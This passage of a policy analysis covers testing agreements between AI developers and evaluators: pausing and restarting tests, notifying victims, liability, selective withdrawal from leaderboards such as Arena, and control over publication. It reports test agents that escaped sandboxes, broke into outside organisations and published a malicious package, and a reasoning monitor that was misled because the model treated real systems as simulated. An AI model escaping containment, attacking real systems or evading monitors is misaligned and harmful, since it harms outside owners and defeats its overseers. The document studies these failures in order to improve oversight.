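at most before anyone could start to make an informed decision. The decision and the shutdown take further time.

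According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most urgent alerts. If they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. A case like September's could therefore run for 45 minutes after the breach before the teams pause it. OpenAI generally aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

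Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the attack. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have left plenty of time. But the malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, so a team working to the same limits might have paused the run after the damage was done. The replay was also an easier test than a live incident, because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like.

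For the most dangerous actions, software should stop the run first, and people should then decide whether to resume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system will sometimes interrupt a legitimate run, but extra testing time can make up for the interruption. The agreement should also specify who pays for continuous monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

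Pausing a third-party test takes longer if the person who sees the alert must first find a contact at another company. There is no such delay if every party can pause the test directly.

Stopping a test quickly depends on someone raising the alarm. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident and about seven months to find the one from January. People can also notice a warning sign and not report it. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. An agreement should let any staff member report a concern directly to the person who can pause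 the test.

### What Anthropic and AISI required before restarting

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed the internal ones fairly soon but kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had restarted, so that pause lasted at most 39 days.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. Before the first run, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the exercise can be solved, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere.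 During the run, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope must alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope.

Under the practices, Anthropic now also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because the old prompts made a claim about the environment that turned out to be false. A false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake, while an instruction still makes sense if the environment is faulty.

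UK AISI had paused its highest-risk tests. It could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, about nine weeks after its own incident, though some security work remained.

Anthropic restarted testing before it had finished investigating why its models behaved as they did, and before METR's independent review. This is defensible for a sealed test, because a working boundary protects outside owners whatever the reason for the model's behavior. It would be harder to defend for a test with internet access, where much more depends on how the model behaves. Anthropic will allow tests with internet access if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

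Anthropic also wrote the restart conditions itself, though it plans to refine them in consultation with its partners. In a testing agreement, the provider, evaluator and environment operator should all have to agree before a test resumes, because each controls something that may have failed and may know of a problem the others have missed. A party that refuses should have to name the unmet condition, to keep a pause from becoming an undeclared withdrawal. Lu adds that restarting requires checking the configuration and reviewing anything saved from the earlier run, such as stored instructions that could trigger the same behaviour again.

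Outside owners should be able to veto the restart only if the new test will involve their systems. Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the three organisations, and if a restart had required every owner's approval, a single unanswered email could have blocked all further testing. The parties should still have to tell the owner, or document their attempts to do so, before they resume.

### Telling the people affected

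The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins. Without notice from the companies, they might have gone on using stolen passwords indefinitely. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be other victims nobody knows about.

Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it identified the incidents, a period that included a weekend. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, while AISI told OpenAI six days after its alert. Investigators need time to work out what happened, but an owner can change a password long before they finish. The first notice should give the time of the contact, the system involved and any credentials the model obtained, and other details can come later.

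Whichever party first confirms the contact should have the duty to warn the system's owner, and no confidentiality clause should delay that warning. If the evaluator needs the provider's permission to warn a victim, it may have to wait for the provider's lawyers to approve the wording. After the first warning, the parties can avoid duplicate messages by naming one point of contact for the owner. If the owner does not respond, the system's hosting company or a national cyber security agency may be able to help.

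### Sharing evidence and investigating independently

A full transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords and personal data. Anthropic said it initially released only one of its transcripts because it needed to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that, without the logs, outsiders could not check the company's claims, including its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

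Anthropic later tested some of those claims and found that the cyber filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. A monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. These findings are more useful than a general assurance, although Anthropic was testing its own safeguards.

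Irregular recommends setting up a transcript-sharing framework before an incident happens. Under a sensible framework, each owner would get everything about its own systems, an independent investigator would get the complete record, and the public would get a redacted version. The agreement should set these terms in advance, because after an incident both companies' lawyers would rather release nothing.

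Anthropic's changing account shows why a company's own report on an incident should not be treated as final. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. In a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but its first account had already shaped the news coverage.

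An agreement should therefore require an independent investigation whenever a test reaches an outside owner's system without permission. The investigator should have no role in the test and should see records from both before and after the incident, since the earlier records may contain warning signs. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and lets METR look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR needs. An agreement could instead extend automatically while material evidence is still missing.

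### Liability and insurance

A testing agreement can divide the cost of an incident among its parties, but it cannot cancel the claims of an outside system's owner, who never signed it. That owner might be a small business with a broken website, facing several foreign companies that each blame the others. The fairest arrangement is for one named party to compensate the owner promptly and recover the money from the others later. The provider is usually the best choice because it has the most money and wanted the model tested.

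The parties can then divide the cost according to who controlled what failed. This would be difficult in the Irregular case, because Irregular ran an environment with an open connection, Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no such connection, and Anthropic concedes that either of them could have checked the connection or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude to repairs, but it does not settle who pays. Disputes over payment are much shorter when the agreement lists who must check each control.

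Two further terms reduce the incentive to hide an incident. Notifying an owner should not count as an admission of fault between the parties, and a party that reports promptly could have its share of the cost capped. Small nonprofit evaluators need a cap in any case, because one serious claim could close them down. The cap should not apply to a party that knew the model was attacking a real system and let it continue.

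The evaluator should check its insurance before the test, because many cyber policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder, and in this case the policyholder's test has attacked somebody else. Professional liability cover may be closer to what an evaluator needs, but some policies exclude deliberate or unauthorised access to computers. The evaluator should tell the insurer that it will run models with safeguards off, and ask in writing whether the policy covers an attack that no person ordered. It should also check how soon it must report a claim, since a break-in may go unnoticed until months after the test.

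### The retrospective right

Anthropic found the fault in Irregular's environment only because it searched its own records after someone else's incident. A smaller company may not have the transcripts or the staff to do that. A commentary in SC Media proposes giving customers the right to learn whether their tests used a configuration later found to be faulty.

The proposal begins with a dated record of each run. The record lists the environment version, the network rules in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, where the evidence is stored, and whether the customer shared any systems with others. The evaluator could then look up which runs used a faulty version instead of reconstructing this from old logs.

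Contracts usually require the evaluator to warn a customer if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. The commentary would extend this duty to any serious defect in an environment that the customer's runs passed through, even if the evaluator found it while testing another company's model. Under such a clause, Irregular would have had to warn every customer whose runs used the open connection, whether or not a model had exploited it. A customer could also ask the evaluator to check the customer's past runs against the defect and report the result.

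Under the proposal, notices cover only material defects, and customers are told only about their own runs. These limits avoid exposing one customer's secrets to another and sending everyone too many notices about trivial bugs, both of which evaluators may worry about. Maintaining the records takes some work, but much less than searching 481 million transcripts.

The commentary is about customers, but an evaluator could use the same right against a provider. If a provider discovers that it served the wrong version of a model or left a hidden filter on, the evaluator may have published a false score that it needs to correct. Each party should therefore keep records of what it controlled.

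The right to ask has to last longer than the period for which evidence is normally kept. If Irregular's customers could have asked only within 90 days of a test, a fault discovered in August would have come too late for them to ask about the January run. It would be reasonable to keep the short record of each run for at least two years, since it contains no test questions or answers and takes up almost no space. The full transcripts can follow the shorter retention periods in the rest of the agreement, unless someone discovers a defect before the deletion date.

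## Opting out and withdrawing a model

A provider may withdraw its model from a test permanently, whereas a pause ends when the parties fix the fault. It can withdraw before signing anything or as late as the week after the report appears. The later it withdraws, the more it knows about how the model performed, and the harder it is for readers to believe that the score did not influence the decision.

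### Five moments to leave

Before there is an agreement, a provider can decline a test for any reason, such as having no engineers to spare before a launch or doubting the evaluator's security. Opting out this early does the least harm to the evidence, because the evaluator's test has produced no results yet. But a provider has usually run its own tests and can guess how its model would do on someone else's, so the missing models may be the ones that would have done worst. A provider could also turn down strict evaluators until a lenient one comes along. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this. An evaluator that compares several providers' models should therefore publish a list of everyone it invited and how they replied, and state in the invitation that it will do so.

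Once the provider sees the test design, it may find real faults, such as errors in the answer key or an environment that can reach an outside owner's systems. The provider should first ask for a correction and leave only if the evaluator refuses. But the design also helps the provider predict its score. A company that knows its model gives in to harmful requests after long conversations may leave a test that consists of them and call it "unrepresentative". Readers can't tell this from an honest objection. The agreement should require objections by a set date before the first run and let the evaluator publish them with a general description of the design.

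During the runs, good reasons to withdraw a model include a security fault, the wrong model version or danger to outsiders. Most of these justify a pause and a repair first. If the provider supplied the wrong version, for example, it can supply the right one, and the evaluator can keep the earlier results, labelled with the version that produced them. Withdrawing during the runs leaves partial results, which mislead readers if the evaluator ran the easy tasks first. Running the tasks in random order avoids this, because the finished tasks are then a fair sample of the whole test.

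Once a provider has seen the results, the only good reason to withdraw them is a fault that made them wrong. It must be a fault the provider would also have reported after a good score. Even then, the evaluator should correct the fault, repeat the test, and publish both sets of results with an explanation.

After publication, a provider can ask for corrections, but it can't undo what readers have learned from the report. It can retire the model, which prevents anyone from repeating the test, or release an update and say the findings are out of date, which is sometimes true. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A lapsed report should stay online with its dates. Otherwise, a company could erase a bad result by releasing a minor update.

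### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective withdrawal comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to score and rank the models. It also tests developers' unreleased models under code names.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and worked out which companies had unreleased models taking part. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. A company did not have to publish every variant's score, so it could test many and show only the best.

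The team tested whether this could change a ranking by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several team members worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

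LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that 50 private tests would raise the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

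Both sides are right about the identical copies. Chance could easily produce the 17-point gap between them, and a company that publishes only the higher-scoring copy ranks higher as a result.

The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's summary of its simulation puts the gain from 10 variants at about 100 points, but its main text puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50. LMArena correctly objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume between variants. Singh and colleagues also did not have the final scores of Meta's private variants, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Meta gained.

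### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose that a provider tests ten equally good variants of a model. All have the same true score μ, and each measured score differs from it by a random error. The standard error σ is the typical size of that difference. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all ten are below zσ is Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that any one of them is. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected score of the best variant:

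E[best of ten] = μ + 1.54σ.

With a standard error of 2 points, the provider gains

1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points

without improving anything. If the true score is 70, the provider will publish about 73 on average and will probably rank above a rival that ran one test of a slightly better model and scored 71. The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for two to about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the provider would choose the lowest score instead, and the same arithmetic would make its model look safer than it is.

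Real variants are neither equally good nor independent. If some are better than others, choosing the top score also tends to select a better model, which is LMArena's main defence of private testing. Variants of one model also tend to get the same questions right, so they share much of their luck. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the gain for ten variants falls to

1.54σ√(1 − ρ).

An auditor should use the correlation ρ that matches the published score, because ρ depends on how the score combines benchmarks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured ρ in a family of closely related models. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they gave each benchmark equal weight. With a standard error of 2, the first value implies a gain of about 1 point and the second a gain of about 2.3.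 The benchmark with fewer questions has noisier scores, so it contributes most of the chance variation in an equally weighted average but very little when the questions are pooled.

Since outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each assumed correlation. They applied this to 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking, in which one model ranked directly above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if there were no hidden variants. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing. One third-placed model's lead was no longer convincing if its developer had tried as few as three variants.

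New data reduce the problem. If the chosen variant's first 1,000 votes put its score 3 points too high and visitors then cast 3,000 more, the error falls to roughly

3 × 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.75 points.

The operators' reply is therefore sound for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. A one-off test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has no later votes, so the evaluator should retest the chosen variant on new questions and use the second score.

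### What Arena changed

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard than the one it released for download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the site and said they would tighten their rules.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 a model that was tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes. The operators had originally promised this label only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel, so the new rule covers more models. But they had also promised to require 2,000 new votes, and the current policy requires only "enough".

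That policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats public and unreleased models differently. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the score. A provider can test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw the model at any time. A provider that wants to list a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model turns out to be different, or the provider makes it unavailable within 30 days, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. The version in force in April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a provider choose the system prompt for its public model, but Arena had dropped the sentence allowing this by October.

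These rules deal well with providers that enter one model and release another, but they still let a provider test many variants and publish only one. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for instance at three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests, compared with about 400 public models. The operators argue that private tests help developers find their best models, which also benefits users. This is a good reason to allow the tests, but it doesn't justify hiding how many there were, since Arena could print "best of 27" beside a score without revealing a trade secret.

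### What one exit does to a comparison

Imagine that an evaluator measures how often five companies' models refuse dangerous requests, and gets 95, 90, 85, 80 and 50 per cent. The average is 80. If the company with the weakest model withdraws after seeing its result, the average rises to

(95 + 90 + 85 + 80) / 4 = 87.5 per cent.

The industry now looks safer, and the company that scored 80 comes last. It has a reason to withdraw too, and if it does, the company that scored 85 comes last. Allowing withdrawal after the results are known can therefore lead companies to drop out one by one, starting with the lowest scorer.

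The four remaining scores in this example are still accurate, because each model answered a fixed set of questions. In a head-to-head comparison, one exit can also change the other models' scores. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The method estimates all the strengths together from the results, so a model's score depends on which models it was compared with and when.

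Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four models, A to D. One kind of task dominated the first half and another kind dominated the second. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first kind but only 20 per cent on the second. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses. B and C ranked higher than when all four models stayed, and A and D ranked lower. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that an exit can reorder a ranking but doesn't measure how often this happens.

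The simulation concerned models that the site's operators remove, but a provider's exit has the same effect. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

An evaluator can limit the damage from a withdrawal by keeping the model's row in the table, with the date and reason. In a head-to-head comparison, the evaluator should also calculate the ranking with and without that model's results, and publish both versions if the order changes.

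### Remedies for selective withdrawal

In a commitment before results, the provider and the evaluator agree before the first run what counts as a finished test, which faults would invalidate it, and that the results will stand whatever they are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, similarly requires a company's report to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the company recorded this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers find preregistration, the scientific version of this practice, stressful and slow but recommend it anyway. If the commitment is private, though, outsiders can't see when someone breaks it.

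A public register of tests that have started shows which ones were never reported. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with positive results. With a register, readers would know that two were missing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. An entry for an AI test could list the evaluator, provider, subject, planned end date and number of model variants. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

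Companies may object that a register would reveal unreleased models. The register could keep an entry sealed until the model's release, or for six months if the company never releases it. A register also needs someone to chase overdue reports, because many sponsors of registered medical trials have published their results late or not at all.

The register can show only that a provider withdrew a model, so a withdrawal notice should give the date, the model version, the number of runs planned and finished, the reason, and whether the provider had seen any scores. US financial rules offer a precedent. When a listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. An evaluator should have the same right of reply.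 A provider can still write "commercial reasons", but such a vague explanation looks suspicious if the provider withdrew a day after seeing its scores.

One remedy is to let the evaluator keep the results it has completed and publish them on the terms that would have applied to the full report. NIST's ARIA agreement already lets NIST keep using answers it generated before a provider left. Keeping completed results is the most effective of these remedies because it removes the motive for leaving after a bad result. It doesn't help if a provider leaves before the first run, and it helps little if the provider can block the report.

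Two parties can write the commitment, the notice and retention into their agreement on their own. A full register needs an organisation to run it, but an evaluator can start one by listing its own tests on its website.

Economic theory also offers a good reason to make withdrawals visible. Economists have long argued that when buyers know a seller has information about quality and can prove it, they treat silence as a bad sign. Sellers with average products then disclose to avoid being mistaken for the worst. This works only if people know that the information exists. A company can therefore withdraw from a secret test without raising suspicion, but withdrawing from a registered one invites readers to assume the worst.

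### Withdrawal without notice

A model can also drop out of a test without anyone announcing it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so an evaluator who did not check that log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

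Evaluators who used the API got a refusal instead, unless they chose to send the question on to Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when the testing company Vals AI included Opus 4.8's answers. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th.

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for all users because of a government order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anyone who started a coding test in June and finished it in July had tested two systems under the same name. On 12 July Arena limited Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards to votes cast from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but the cut-off matches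 the day the model came back. This is a good approach because the leaderboards no longer mix results from the two systems and readers can see when the scores changed.

An evaluator can detect many unannounced changes by asking the same control questions every day. Suppose that a model gets 80 per cent of 200 such questions right. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points,

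so a drop to 78 means little, while a drop to 70 is a good reason to ask the provider what it has changed. The table gives other warning signs and suggests terms for each kind of change.

| Change | How the evaluator can notice | What the agreement should require |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model | Control questions; any version identifier returned with an answer | The old version stays available until the test ends |
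| New filter or substitute model | A daily count of refusals; logs of which model answered | Notice before the change, and a label on every substituted answer |
| Retirement | The provider's published schedule | Access until 30 days after the report, so that others can repeat the test |
| Lower rate limit | Slower answers and more error messages | A minimum number of queries an hour, with extra days for any shortfall |
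| Suspended account | Failed logins | A reason within one working day, and a named person who can restore access |

Rate limits are easy to overlook because the evaluator still has access. A test of 40,000 queries takes 40 hours at 1,000 queries an hour. If the provider cuts the limit to 100, it takes 400 hours, or almost 17 days of continuous running. A test scheduled for ten days would end with at most 24,000 queries done, even though the provider had not formally withdrawn anything. The provider may just be short of computing power, so the agreement should restore the lost time whatever the reason.

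### Anthropic's cut-off of OpenAI

Account revocation is the bluntest form of withdrawal, and a commercial dispute can cause it, as when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to build competing products.

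Sources told Wired that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools, compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding and creative writing, and tested how it responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that OpenAI said it had used the access to measure progress, not to work on its own code. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called such comparisons standard in the industry and said Anthropic's decision to withdraw access was disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

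Anthropic was sensible to make an exception for benchmarks and safety tests when it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, because a dispute over coding tools is no reason to stop a rival from checking whether Claude is safe. But the promise quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* did not specify how much access OpenAI would get, how long it would last, or who would decide whether a use counted as evaluation.

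That last question is difficult because the same test can serve both purposes. If OpenAI learns that Claude handles a prompt about self-harm better than its own model does, it may report a safety finding, improve its product, or both. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be strict. It had earlier cut off Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was rumoured to be buying. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

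A testing agreement between competitors should define evaluation by what the tester does with the model's answers. It could permit scoring and publishing them, and forbid training on them or copying them into a product. If the provider suspects a breach, it should have to name the activity and be allowed to suspend only the accounts involved. Tests already under way should continue while a neutral person decides whether there was a breach, unless the tests put someone in danger.

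### When the evaluator should leave

Evaluators also need the right to opt out. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to give the model its verified tests because it did not want to expose its private puzzles. It publicly explained why and offered to post results if it could test without handing over the questions. This is a good way to refuse, because readers learned why the score was missing and Anthropic learned what would change the foundation's mind.

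An evaluator should refuse to continue if the provider won't identify the model it is supplying, or makes further access depend on a favourable conclusion. It should also leave if it cannot run the test safely and the other parties will not fix the problem. The decision is harder when access is limited. If the provider allows only four days of queries, for example, and that is enough to answer a narrow question, the evaluator can report that answer and explain the limits. It should leave if the provider intends to present the test as a thorough assessment.

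An evaluator that leaves may lose its fee and the chance to test the next model, while the provider looks for someone less demanding. The agreement should require the provider to pay for finished work and prohibit it from closing the evaluator's ordinary accounts in retaliation. It should also let the evaluator have its name removed from the system card or add a sentence explaining its role, because readers who see a respected evaluator's name there will assume the evaluator was satisfied.

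The evaluator should be free to say publicly that it left a test. A standard confidentiality clause may forbid it from even acknowledging the test, so the agreement needs an exception. The evaluator could disclose the model, the dates, how much of the test it had finished and a short reason. For an unreleased model, the statement could wait until the release or for 90 days, whichever comes first. The provider should be able to publish a reply but not veto the statement.

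Such a statement also helps the next evaluator. American auditing standards require a new auditor to ask the previous one about the reasons for the change before accepting the work. The previous auditor needs the client's permission to answer, and a client's refusal to give it is a warning sign. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice if their agreements let them answer one another's questions.

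## Who decides what is published

If the agreement gives a provider the right to approve the report, the provider can keep the results of a completed test from the public. For readers, this is much like a withdrawal after the provider has seen the scores, except that they may never learn of the test. Suppose evaluators complete 100 tests and find a serious problem in 30 of them, and providers block half of those 30 reports. Every published report is accurate, but only 15 of the 85, about 18 per cent, describe a serious problem, compared with 30 per cent of all the tests.

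In a well-known case from medicine, a company allowed a study and then used its contract to delay publication. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a widely prescribed thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. Her contract required the company's written consent before she could publish. She found the cheaper drugs equivalent, and a leading medical journal was about to print the study in January 1995 when she withdrew it under threat of legal action. It was published in 1997. An evaluator should therefore negotiate publication and withdrawal terms together.

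### From full approval to a check of the facts

Publication terms range from a veto to a chance to correct mistakes.

| Terms | What the provider can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Block the report or any part of it | Publish what the provider accepts |
| Approval of evidence | Keep non-public evidence out of the report | Publish its own conclusions, perhaps with less support |
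| Defined redactions | Remove the kinds of information listed in the agreement | Publish the rest, mark the gaps and dispute them in public |
| Factual review | Point out errors before publication | Decide whether to correct them |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required the evaluator to submit any publication to OpenAI and wait for written approval. OpenAI explained that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit approval to those grounds. If OpenAI had not released a model by the proposed publication date, the model's outputs and any work the evaluator had produced by using it were also confidential. Under that definition, if OpenAI abandoned a model because of a test, the evidence would stay confidential. Another, milder excerpt ends most confidentiality after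 two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on publicly available models.

One of the contracts also made its own terms confidential, so an evaluator could not have told readers about the veto without permission. OpenAI has allowed such disclosure. METR (2026) opened its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A lawyer can judge whether a sentence reveals a secret, but a communications team is a poor choice to approve a safety report because its job is to protect the company's reputation.

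A provider can approve which evidence is published while the evaluator decides the conclusions. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a private report each. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but they had no editorial control. Under this arrangement, a company can still weaken a damaging conclusion by removing the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

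Under factual review, the provider cannot remove anything. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, follows roughly this process. It sends the agency a draft, considers the comments and normally publishes them with the final report. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to this for embedded evaluators, and expecting them to would be unreasonable, because those evaluators may see customers' data or unrepaired security flaws. Factual review suits tests of public models, where the evaluator has seen nothing secret.

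### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. None of these people agreed to be named, so outsiders cannot check how far the demands went.

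Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI replied that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The replies contradict the sources less than they seem to. Anthropic described its current conversations, which may have changed since 5 October, and confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text, but a right over confidential information can have the same effect. Confidentiality clauses like the one Reuters saw are common in business, and how much they restrict depends on how they define "confidential". Under the definition in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, every answer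 from an unreleased model is confidential, so a report on that model would contain little that the evaluator could publish freely. When reviewing a draft agreement, it helps to read the definition before the publication clause.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence

The strongest argument for some provider control is that publication is irreversible. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a company let embedded staff publish whatever they saw, it could lose any claim against a rival that copied its training methods.

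Security is another good reason to delay publishing full details of a test. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a full description of such flaws before OpenAI could fix them would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitors.

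The companies also worry that people will take secrets to a rival, or that thieves will steal them from an evaluator. Both dangers are real. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But control over reports does little about either danger, because a person can pass on a training method without publishing anything. The waiting periods discussed earlier and internal security would do more. For example, METR restricts logins for most of its services to approved devices and lets its researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see (METR, 2026).

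The evaluators' main argument is that the information a company wants to keep secret is often the same information that reveals the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the sample size and the wording and framing of the questions. If Anthropic had been able to redact those details as confidential, readers would have had to take METR's word that the survey was weak.

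Many of these conflicts can be solved by rewording. The evaluator can state a finding in full and describe the secret behind it in general terms. For example, it can report that a training method rewarded concealment but leave out the formula. The provider should have to propose such a rewording before it removes a passage. If no rewording works, someone who has read the original can tell the public whether the missing text matters. METR (2026) did this in March, when it compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria.

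### Anthropic's agreement with METR

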